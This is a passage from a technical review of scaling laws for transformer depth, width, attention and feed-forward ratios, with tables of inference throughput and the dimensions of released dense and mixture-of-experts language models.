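penalty = 0.18/width^0.35 × (layers − critical layers)/critical layers

with critical layers = 2.43 × ln(width). Their own billion-parameter runs contradict it on the shallow side. For a width of 1,792 the critical depth is 18 layers, so their 24-layer model gets a penalty of 0.004 nats, while their 12-layer model of about equal size gets none. In training, the 12-layer model had the higher loss, by 0.026 nats. The law's typical error over all their runs is 0.113 nats, more than four times that gap.

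### The factor against other people's runs

The aspect-ratio factor of Bian and colleagues can be checked against sweeps that they did not use. Each row below compares two models of similar size, and the last column is the rise that the factor gives for the same change in aspect ratio:

| Runs by | Change of shape | Measured rise in loss | Rise by the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahim and Karim | 24 layers of width 1,792 to 12 of width 2,560 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
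| McLeish and colleagues | 50 layers of width 1,536 to 12 of width 3,072 | at most about 2% | 2.3% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 48 layers of width 1,600 to 6 of width 4,288 | within 3% | 5.1% |

The factor is too harsh in every row, especially for the 6-layer model, though it is about right for moderate changes. Being too harsh is the safer error for someone who wants to build a shallow model.

The way Bian and colleagues counted parameters probably explains part of it. They matched models by total size, including the two tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, these tables hold much of the smallest models' parameters. The deepest model in the 80-million-parameter group has 22 layers of width 384, and the tables hold about half of its parameters, leaving about 39 million in the layers. The shallowest has 3 layers of width 640, and the tables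 hold about four fifths, leaving about 15 million in the layers.

Some of the fitted penalty for a high aspect ratio therefore comes from having fewer parameters in the layers. The tables hold less than a fifth of the parameters in the billion-parameter models, so the same ratio should hurt those models less. A law that counted the tables separately could remove this distortion.

### What the Morph timings measure

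Bian and colleagues generated variants of an existing 24-layer model, Open-LM-1B, by changing its aspect ratio. They timed each variant, used the law to predict its loss, trained the three most promising ones on the same 30 billion tokens, and compared them on accuracy tests. The 12-layer model became Morph-1B, which ran 1.8 times as fast as the 24-layer variant.

All three averaged 0.52 on the accuracy tests, but that figure is rounded to two decimals, so their scores could differ by nearly one percentage point. The fitted law predicts that Morph-1B should have a loss about 0.035 nats higher than the 24-layer model, after allowing for its greater number of parameters. A gap that small could easily disappear in the average of a few tests, so the equal scores do not rule it out.

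The timings are more revealing when divided by the number of layers and by the 256 tokens. The table adds two older open models with the same 24 layers of width 2,048, timed in the same way on one A100:

| Model | Layers | Width | Time for 256 tokens (s) | Time per layer per token (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morph-1B-v1 | 24 | 2,048 | 3.61 | 0.59 |
| Morph-1B-v2 | 16 | 2,560 | 2.57 | 0.63 |
| Morph-1B | 12 | 3,072 | 1.96 | 0.64 |
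| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 2,048 | 2.55 | 0.42 |
| Neox-1.3B | 24 | 2,048 | 3.99 | 0.65 |

Each layer has 2.25 times as many parameters in the third row as in the first, but takes only 9 percent longer. The chip can read a layer of width 2,048 in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so most of the 0.59 milliseconds must be framework overhead, which hardly depends on width.

The last two rows support this reading. OPT-1.3B and Neox-1.3B have the same depth and width as Morph-1B-v1, yet OPT-1.3B took 2.55 seconds and Neox-1.3B took 3.99. The difference must come from the design of the layers or the code that runs them. OPT-1.3B, with 24 layers, was slightly faster than Morph-1B-v2, with 16. On this set-up, a builder could have saved as much time by copying the OPT implementation as by removing a third of the layers.

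Software with less overhead per layer would shrink Morph-1B's speed advantage but not remove it. The A100 needs about 1.6 milliseconds to read the parameters of the 24-layer model and 1.8 for the 12-layer one. If the overhead were 0.11 milliseconds per layer, the low estimate from Chen's timings on an H100, the totals would be about 4.2 and 3.1 milliseconds per token, and the speedup would fall from 1.8 to about 1.4.

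Bian and colleagues also ran timings in vLLM, which serves models more efficiently than the Hugging Face code used for the table. Latency again rose linearly with the number of layers. In further tests on variants of 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the wider and shallower ones generated more tokens per second at every batch size and produced the first token sooner. It is therefore well established that wider, shallower models are faster on a single chip, but how much faster depends on the software as much as on the shape.

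### Changing the width without changing the depth

A year later, in *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, Bian, Venkataraman and two co-authors studied the factors that the aspect ratio leaves out. They kept the number of layers constant at each model size and varied the other dimensions, because removing layers greatly changes both accuracy and the compute required.

In the formula N ≈ 12 × layers × width², a model with a given N and a given number of layers can have only one width. The team got round this by detaching the attention heads from the width. They set the length of each head to 64 or 128 numbers and chose the number of heads freely, so the combined length of the heads no longer had to equal the width. The parameters of one layer are then

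2 × width × (query length + key-value length) + 3 × width × feed-forward size

where the query length is the number of query heads times the length of a head, and the key-value length is the same product for the key-value heads. At equal N and equal depth, a wider model has fewer heads, a smaller feed-forward block, or both. Two numbers describe the choice. One is the MLP-to-attention ratio r. The other is width/√N, which allows a comparison between models of different sizes.

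They trained more than 200 models, each on about 100 tokens per parameter except the 3-billion-parameter ones. The models of 80, 145 and 297 million parameters all have 12 layers, the 1-billion models 16 and the 3-billion models 28. At each of the three smaller sizes, the loss followed a U-shaped curve against width/√N when r was constant, and against r when width was constant. A model can thus be too wide or too narrow, and it can devote too much or too little to attention.

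Their law takes two steps. The first finds the lowest loss L_opt that any shape reaches at the given N and D, either from Hoffmann's formula or from a search over trained models. The second multiplies it by a correction for each of the two numbers, with x = width/√N:

L = (a₀ + a₁ ln x + a₂/x) × (b₀ + b₁ ln r + b₂/r) × L_opt

In each bracket, the logarithm rises with its variable and the reciprocal falls, which produces the U shape. Setting the derivative of the first bracket to zero gives a₁/x = a₂/x², so the best x is simply a₂/a₁. The best r is b₂/b₁ in the same way. With the constants fitted to the three smaller sizes, these are

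x = 0.0078/0.0974 = 0.080 and r = 0.0065/0.0063 = 1.03

At 1 billion parameters, the best width is therefore about 2,500, and the best model splits its parameters almost equally between attention and feed-forward blocks.

Both curves are shallow near their minimum. Doubling the width from its best value raises the predicted loss by 0.7 percent, and halving it raises the loss by 1.2 percent. Increasing r from 1.03 to 4.8, the value in Llama 3.2 1B, also raises the loss by 1.2 percent. Excluding models with r below 0.5 or above 5 improved the predictions, so the curve for r has little support outside that range.

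Multiplying the corrections assumes that the best width does not depend on r. Adding them instead predicted losses about equally well, but a single correction for the product of x and r did clearly worse.

### The most accurate shape is not the fastest

The team built models to this recipe and named them Panda. To get faster models, they instead looked for the shape with the highest measured throughput whose predicted loss was no higher than that of the matching Llama 3.2 shape, and named the results Surefire. The loss varied irregularly with the number of query heads per key-value head, so they left this number out of the law and chose it last, trying the possible values one by one.

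For a fair comparison, they also trained the Llama 3.2 shapes from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens. Accuracy is the average over nine tests, and throughput comes from vLLM on an H200, a newer NVIDIA chip, with 128 requests of 4,096 input and 1,024 output tokens:

| Model | Width | r | Query heads per key-value head | Loss | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B shape | 2,048 | 4.8 | 4 | 2.803 | 54.9 | 9,306 |
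| Panda-1B | 2,560 | 1.07 | 4 | 2.782 | 57.0 | 6,218 |
| Surefire-1B | 2,560 | 3.6 | 9 | 2.804 | 55.4 | 11,283 |
| Llama 3.2 3B shape | 3,072 | 3.0 | 3 | 2.625 | 61.9 | 4,311 |
| Panda-3B | 4,096 | 1.0 | 3 | 2.619 | 62.5 | 3,335 |
| Surefire-3B | 4,096 | 1.0 | 7 | 2.620 | 62.6 | 4,842 |

Panda-1B had the lowest loss of all the 1-billion-parameter shapes the team trained, which is good evidence for the law at that size. But its loss was 0.021 nats lower than the Llama shape's, which is about the variation that Kaplan and colleagues saw between repeated runs. About a third of its 2.1-point accuracy gain comes from one test, CoQA, which asks questions during a conversation. At 3 billion parameters, the Panda shape's loss was only 0.006 nats lower than the Llama shape's.

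Panda-1B is also a third slower than the Llama shape. Its many attention heads require a key-value cache 2.25 times as large per token as the Llama shape's. Surefire-1B gives up Panda's 0.02-nat advantage in loss and produces 81 percent more tokens per second. This trade-off is possible because the loss curve is flat near its minimum, as it is for depth and width.

In the 3-billion models, the speed gain comes from sharing each key-value head among more query heads. Panda-3B and Surefire-3B have the same width, the same feed-forward size and almost the same loss. Surefire-3B shares each key-value head among seven query heads instead of three, and its throughput is 45 percent higher. Panda-3B, which has the same sharing as the Llama shape, is 23 percent slower than the Llama shape. So at this size the new width and r slowed the model, and the additional sharing more than made up for it.

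The team did not train the Llama 3.2 3B shape with more query heads sharing each key-value head, which is the control that would show how much the shape itself contributes. With six query heads per key-value head, that shape would store a smaller cache than Surefire-3B does. It is hard to predict whether its loss would be worse, because loss responded so irregularly to sharing.

### Where the 42 percent comes from

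The headline figure of 42 percent more throughput is the largest gain in the vLLM tests on an A100. The team reported results for two chips, two serving programs and four batch sizes. These are the gains of Surefire over the Llama shape of the same size:

| Chip and software | Size | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, vLLM | 1B | 10% | 26% | 18% | 25% |
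| A100, vLLM | 3B | 11% | 21% | 42% | 21% |
| A100, SGLang | 1B | 18% | 30% | 24% | 30% |
| A100, SGLang | 3B | 12% | 19% | 25% | 28% |
| H200, vLLM | 1B | 5% | 12% | 17% | 21% |
| H200, vLLM | 3B | 2% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| H200, SGLang | 1B | 23% | 27% | 40% | 47% |
| H200, SGLang | 3B | −2% | 4% | 15% | 17% |

The typical gain is closer to 20 percent, and in one case Surefire-3B was slightly slower. A plausible explanation for the 42 percent gain is the A100's 40-gigabyte memory. The two models' dimensions imply 8 key-value heads in the Llama 3.2 3B shape and 6 in Surefire-3B. At 5,120 tokens, each request's cache therefore takes up 587 megabytes with the Llama shape and 440 with Surefire. For 64 requests, that comes to 37.6 and 28.2 gigabytes, on top of more than 6 gigabytes for the parameters. All 64 requests fit in memory with Surefire but not with the Llama shape, so some of the Llama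 shape's requests have to wait.

With 128 requests, neither model fits in memory, and the gain falls back to 21 percent. The H200 has far more memory, so both models fit at every batch size, and the gain with vLLM is at most 12 percent for the 3-billion-parameter models.

Arithmetic does not explain the gains. By the team's own count, the operations for one token are

2N + 2 × layers × tokens in the cache × query length

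At the same r, wider models have a shorter query length and need fewer operations. Surefire-3B has a lower r than the Llama shape, so its query length is longer, and with 4,096 tokens in the cache it needs about 8 percent more operations per token. It is still faster because it reads and stores a smaller cache.

This also limits what the results mean for latency. The team measured throughput for 16 or more simultaneous requests with long prompts, the conditions in which cache reads take up the most time. Surefire has as many layers as the Llama shape, so the framework overhead per token should be about the same. In every row the gain is smallest at the smallest batch size, and the team reported no throughput for a single user. A builder with a strict limit on per-token latency and few users at a time should expect a gain of much less than 20 percent.

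The search procedure would also work with a latency limit, because it needs only a measured speed for each candidate. A builder could time single requests on the target machine and let the number of layers vary as well. The scaling law would then need a correction for depth, which the two-step formula lacks.

### Coefficients that move with size

The team tested in stages how well the law predicts larger models from smaller ones. They fitted the corrections to the 80-million models and predicted the 145-million ones, then used both sizes to predict the 297-million models, and all three to predict the 1-billion models. The predicted order of the shapes closely matched the measured order at each step.

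Extrapolating to 3 billion parameters went less well. The team predicted the losses at that size twice, once from a fit to all four smaller sizes and once from a fit to the 1-billion-parameter models alone. The second fit had smaller errors and ranked the shapes better, even though it used less data. This suggests that the corrections themselves change with size.

The constants confirm it:

| Fitted to | a₁ | a₂ | Best width/√N | Best r |
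|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 145 and 297 million | 0.0974 | 0.0078 | 0.080 | 1.03 |
| 1 billion only | 0.238 | 0.0176 | 0.074 | 1.23 |

Fitting the constants to the 1-billion models instead of the small ones changes the best shape only a little, but it makes the loss rise much faster as the width moves away from its best value. Halving the width from that value now raises the loss by 3.8 percent, about three times as much as with the constants from the small models. If this steepening is real, measurements on small models understate how much a poor choice of width raises the loss in a large one. The 1-billion runs only cover widths from 2,048 to 2,816, so the steeper curve is an extrapolation beyond that range. The opposite happens for r, where the increase in loss from using a value of 4 falls from about 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

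The team then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the shape that the 1-billion fit recommends. Its loss was 2.606, compared with 2.619 for Panda-3B and 2.625 for the Llama shape. Its average accuracy was 62.5 percent, the same as Panda-3B's. They concluded that a builder should fit the law to models about a third of the target size. That is affordable when the target is 3 billion parameters. At 70 billion, it would mean training many shapes of more than 20 billion parameters each, which few developers would pay for.

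The models of 80, 145 and 297 million parameters all have 12 layers, so the larger ones are wider, and this may also hide a poor choice of shape. In *How to scale your HEP ML models*, families of particle-physics models that grew only in width still followed smooth scaling laws, although none of the models had the best aspect ratio. The paper's explanation is that every model in such a family is off by a similar amount. A law can therefore fit smoothly even when all the models have too few or too many layers.

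Neither Bian study trained a model larger than 3 billion parameters, and both laws cover only dense models. For mixture-of-experts models, the team measured speed but not loss. At a constant number of active parameters, throughput was higher in wider models and in models with a larger share of their parameters in experts and a smaller share in attention. Both laws also describe pre-training, but Tay and colleagues found in 2021 that shape matters much more after fine-tuning. The 12-layer Morph-1B matched its 24-layer counterpart before fine-tuning, and nobody has compared the two afterwards.

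## What released models show

The controlled comparisons of shape stop at a few billion parameters, but developers publish the dimensions of much larger models. These dimensions show what each developer chose, given its own data and chips, but they don't show how another shape would have performed.

### Dense models

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the dimensions of all three Llama 3 sizes. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists layers and heads but no widths. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives 29.3 billion parameters outside the embedding table for the largest dense Gemma 4 model. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), a study of that model's attention heads, gives a width of 5,376 and about 488 million parameters per layer. Together, the two parameter counts imply 60 layers.

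| Model | Year | Layers | Width | Aspect ratio | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 2023 | 40 | 5,120 | 128 | 1.8 | 140 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 32 | 4,096 | 128 | 15 | 1,900 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 80 | 8,192 | 102 | 15 | 210 |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 126 | 16,384 | 130 | 15.6 | 39 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 28 | not listed | – | 36 | 60,000 |
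| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 36 | not listed | – | 36 | 4,500 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 64 | not listed | – | 36 | 1,100 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 60 | 5,376 | 90 | not given | – |

Every model with a published token count is above Hoffmann and colleagues' 20 tokens per parameter. Bian and colleagues put Llama 3 8B at 93 times that ratio and Gemma 2 9B, which Google trained on 8 trillion tokens, at 44 times. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 12B was trained on 12 trillion tokens, which is 1,000 per parameter, or 50 times the ratio. Qwen3-0.6B is at 3,000 times the ratio, or 60,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 16,000 in Dremov and colleagues' longest runs.

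Within a family, the number of training tokens hardly changes with model size. Alibaba trained all its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, and Meta trained all three Llama 3 sizes on about 15 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, Llama 3 8B would have used about 1 percent of Meta's corpus. The ratio in the last column therefore mostly results from two separate decisions, how much text to collect and how large a model to offer. Bian and colleagues also describe developers as fixing the model size and the corpus in advance.

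Llama 3 405B is the exception. Meta fitted its own scaling laws and chose a size that was roughly compute-optimal for 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The result was 39 tokens per parameter, so a developer can follow the compute-optimal method and still end up at about twice the 2022 ratio of 20.

### Shape has barely moved

The aspect ratios in the table lie between 90 and 130, although the models differ 50-fold in size. GPT-3 already had a ratio of 128 in 2020. The best ratio rises with model size on Levine and colleagues' curve and falls on Sun and colleagues', but released dense models follow neither trend. Their ratios are also higher than the constant best ratio of 64 that Liu and Gore estimated. By Liu and Gore's formula, the extra width raises Llama 3 8B's loss by only about 0.01 nats.

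Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers at a width of 4,096, is also close to the shape calculated earlier for a fixed time per token on an H100, which had 34 layers at the same width. This may be chance, since GPT-3 had the same ratio of width to depth before the H100 existed.

Small models for phones and laptops seem to be deeper relative to their width. Gemma 4 E2B and E4B have 35 and 42 layers, more than Llama 3 8B, but only 1.9 and 3.9 billion parameters outside their embedding tables. The formula N ≈ 12 × layers × width² puts their aspect ratios at about 60 and 67. The formula overstates the width of Gemma 4 31B by a fifth, so the true ratios are probably lower. This shape suits devices with slow memory, where the overhead of an extra layer matters little.

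Alibaba took a different approach with Qwen3. The 0.6B and 1.7B models both have 28 layers, and the 4B and 8B models both have 36, so the larger model in each pair is bigger only because its layers are bigger.

The KV cache has changed much more than the aspect ratio. Llama 2 13B gives every query head its own key-value head. Llama 3 has 8 key-value heads at every size, so 4, 8 or 16 query heads share each one. In Gemma 4, most layers look back over only a limited stretch of text, and the larger models reuse keys as values in the remaining layers. At 8 bits per number, the cache for a 32,000-token context takes up 1.1 gigabytes in Gemma 4 31B. It would take up about 2.1 gigabytes in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about a quarter of the parameters.

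Llama 3 also puts far more of each layer into the feed-forward (MLP) block than the best shapes in *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*. Its dimensions imply an MLP-to-attention ratio of 4.2 at 8 billion parameters and 4.7 at 70 billion, while the fitted optimum for the small models in that study was about 1. Developers may be accepting a slightly higher loss for more speed, as with Surefire-1B, or they may simply be following earlier Llama and Qwen models, which show the same pattern.

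### Mixture-of-experts models have two sizes

In June 2026, Gemma 4 31B was the highest-ranked dense open model on Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. All seven open models listed above it were mixture-of-experts models. These models use only a few of their experts (feed-forward blocks) for each token, so their active parameter count is much smaller than their total.

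The table below covers NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family and the two DeepSeek-V4 models, and draws on *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). NVIDIA counts the two halves of an ordinary transformer layer as separate layers. For example, *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) lists the 52 layers of Nemotron 3 Nano as 23 expert layers, 6 attention layers and 23 Mamba-2 layers. A Mamba-2 layer replaces attention and keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache. The table therefore halves NVIDIA's layer counts of 52, 88 and 108.

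| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Layers | Width | Aspect ratio | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 31.6 | 3.6 | about 26 | 2,688 | 103 | 790 | 6,900 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120.6 | 12.7 | about 44 | 4,096 | 93 | 210 | 2,000 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 | 55 | about 54 | 8,192 | 152 | 36 | 360 |
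| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 43 | 4,096 | 95 | 110 | 2,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 61 | 7,168 | 118 | 21 | 670 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is almost exactly at Hoffmann's ratio of training tokens to parameters if all its parameters are counted, and more than 30 times above it if only the active ones are. The right count depends on whether the budget limits memory or training compute. Memory scales with total parameters, but training compute scales with active ones, so by C ≈ 6ND the model used about a quarter of the compute of Llama 3 405B despite having four times as many parameters in total.

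A mixture-of-experts model's quality falls between that of a dense model with its active parameter count and one with its total parameter count. Alibaba found that its mixture-of-experts models performed like dense Qwen3 models with five times as many active parameters. By that rule, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, performs like a dense model with about 15 billion. However, it is likely to have more overhead per token than the dense 14B model because it has 48 layers instead of 40.

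Time per token also depends on batch size. For a single user, the chip reads only the experts that the user's token activates. A batch reads many more because each user's token activates its own set. Nemotron 3 Nano activates 6 of its 128 routed experts per token. If the choices were random, a batch of 16 would need 54 percent of the experts in each layer, and a batch of 64 would need 95 percent. The speed advantage from reading fewer experts therefore shrinks as a server gets busier, although the arithmetic per token stays low.

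Google's Gemma 4 family includes a dense 31B model and a 26B mixture-of-experts model that take up similar amounts of memory, 19.2 and 16.2 gigabytes at about 4 bits per parameter. The mixture-of-experts model uses only 2.8 gigabytes of its parameters for each token. On an L4 chip serving one user, reading the parameters would take at least 64 milliseconds per token for the dense model and 9 for the mixture-of-experts model. The dense model scored 1451 on Arena and the mixture-of-experts model 1438, each with a margin of error of 8 points. The gap was wider on a test of finding details in long texts, where the dense model scored 66.4 and the mixture-of-experts model 44.1. A builder with a tight latency limit and enough memory would probably accept the lower scores.

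The number of active parameters doesn't determine which model is faster either. NVIDIA reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 55 billion active parameters, had 4.8 times the throughput of Kimi K2.6, which has 32 billion. Each request had 8,000 input and 64,000 output tokens. Most of Ultra's layers have no cache that grows with the length of the text, which helps greatly with replies that long. But NVIDIA ran its own model in its own serving software and the others in vLLM. In an earlier comparison, it measured a 7.5-fold advantage for Nemotron 3 Super over Qwen3.5-122B, which it ran at 16 bits. Precision alone can explain much of such a gap. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's 4-bit format gave the newer Super 2.43 times the throughput of the 16-bit version.

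Even width is ambiguous in these models. The experts in Nemotron 3 Super work on vectors of length 1,024, a quarter of the model's width. DeepSeek-V4 carries four parallel vectors of the full width from layer to layer. An aspect ratio of 93 or 118 therefore doesn't mean the same thing in these models as it does in Llama.

### The reasons developers give

Meta trained the smaller Llama 3 models for much longer than is compute-optimal, mainly because they then perform better "at the same inference budget", an advantage the recalculated laws also predict. It chose grouped-query attention to speed up replies and shrink the cache, and a dense design to keep training stable. Meta wrote that Llama 3's architecture otherwise does not deviate significantly from Llama 2's, and it credited the improvement mainly to better data and more training.

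Alibaba also used scaling laws for Qwen3, but to choose each model's learning rate and batch size. It describes the dense models' architecture as similar to Qwen2.5's.

NVIDIA gives the most detailed argument about width, in its report on Nemotron 3 Super. When a server has to answer quickly, most of the time goes to reading the active experts' parameters, and the size of each expert matrix is the vector length times the expert's inner size. When a server handles many users across many chips, most of the time goes to sending vectors to the chips that hold the chosen experts. Shorter vectors speed up both steps. NVIDIA argues that cutting the number of active experts or their inner size would hurt quality, so it shortened the vectors instead. Each layer compresses them from 4,096 to 1,024 numbers before they reach the experts and expands them again afterwards. NVIDIA used the time saved to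 include four times as many experts, of which each token uses 22.

This is consistent with the advice to build wide, shallow models. Bian and colleagues kept the parameter count fixed, so a wider model needed fewer layers, whereas NVIDIA assumes a fixed number of layers, so wider vectors only add parameters to read and data to send.

Memory is the other limit developers mention. Ladhak and colleagues chose a dense design for Koi-4B because a 4-billion-parameter model fits on small devices that can't hold a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion total parameters. They trained it on 7 trillion tokens, or 1,750 per parameter. Google designed Gemma 4 for a range of on-device hardware and lists the memory each model needs, with and without its cache. The smallest Gemma 4 model takes up 0.8 gigabytes in the format for phones.

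Reasons for a particular number of layers are harder to find. The DeepSeek and Meta reports give little explanation of why a model has 32 layers rather than 20. DeepSeek lists its layer counts, 43 and 61, as settings alongside the number of heads, and Meta gives its own in a table of dimensions.

### Smaller models that run slower than larger ones

The earlier comparisons were between models of equal size, but a smaller model can also be slower than a much larger one. MiniCPM-1B, with about 1 billion parameters, took longer than Qwen2.5-14B, with 14 billion, in the single-request test that Bian and colleagues also used for Morph-1B.

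At 16 bits per parameter, an A100 takes about 18 milliseconds to read the 14B model's parameters and a little over 1 millisecond to read the 1B model's. MiniCPM-1B must therefore have spent more than 16 milliseconds per token on something else, probably framework overhead. Each layer of Bian and colleagues' own 24-layer model took about 0.6 milliseconds in the same software, so a small model would reach 18 milliseconds with only about 30 layers. The result depends heavily on that software. With 0.11 milliseconds of overhead per layer, the low estimate from Chen's timings, a 1B model would need about 150 layers to be as slow.

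*Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B produced more tokens per second than Qwen3-0.6B, which has the same number of layers and less than half the parameters. The paper attributes the larger model's speed to its greater width, higher MLP-to-attention ratio and larger number of query heads sharing each key-value head.

All six dense Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, have 8 key-value heads, so the smallest has an unusually large cache for its size. If the 0.6-billion-parameter model's heads have a length of 128, as in Llama 3.1 8B, a request of 5,120 tokens would need 587 megabytes of cache. Two such requests would take up as much memory as the model's parameters, and 16 would take up nearly eight times as much. On a busy server, the chip would spend most of its memory-reading time on the cache, so having fewer parameters would hardly reduce latency.

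### Why common shapes need not be the best ones

The shapes of the models in the two tables were not chosen independently. NVIDIA used 52 layers in Nemotron 3 Nano, in the earlier dense Nemotron-H 8B (configuration in *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining*, 2026) and in Koi-4B. DeepSeek-V4 keeps the settings of DeepSeek-V3 unless its report mentions a change. Llama 3 8B, Nemotron-H 8B, Nemotron 3 Super and DeepSeek-V4-Flash all have a width of 4,096, though their total parameter counts range from 8 to 284 billion. Developers have good reasons to reuse a shape that their software already runs well, but the repetition adds no evidence that the shape is the best one.

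Sometimes a developer can't change a model's shape because it is building on one that is already trained. NVIDIA started Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning from the trained parameters of Nemotron 3 Super and Nano, then trained each for another trillion tokens to imitate a larger model. A new shape would have meant repeating the original 25 trillion tokens of training. Imitation also makes token counts harder to compare, because the larger model supplies probabilities for many possible next tokens at each position, which is more information than the text alone provides.

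Differences in data and training also affect performance much more than shape does. Alibaba found that, before fine-tuning for chat, Qwen3-8B performed about as well as Qwen2.5-14B, and Qwen3-32B about as well as Qwen2.5-72B. One generation improved performance about as much as doubling the parameter count. By Hoffmann's formula, about 20 percent more parameters would recover the 0.01 nats that Llama 3 8B may lose through its shape. A comparison between developers or generations can't detect an effect that small, so a model's success is almost no evidence about whether its aspect ratio was right.

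The record also covers only developers who publish their models' dimensions. In the Arena ranking in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranks first, but its total and active parameter counts are blank. If developers of closed models have found that much shallower models serve users better, these tables would not show it.
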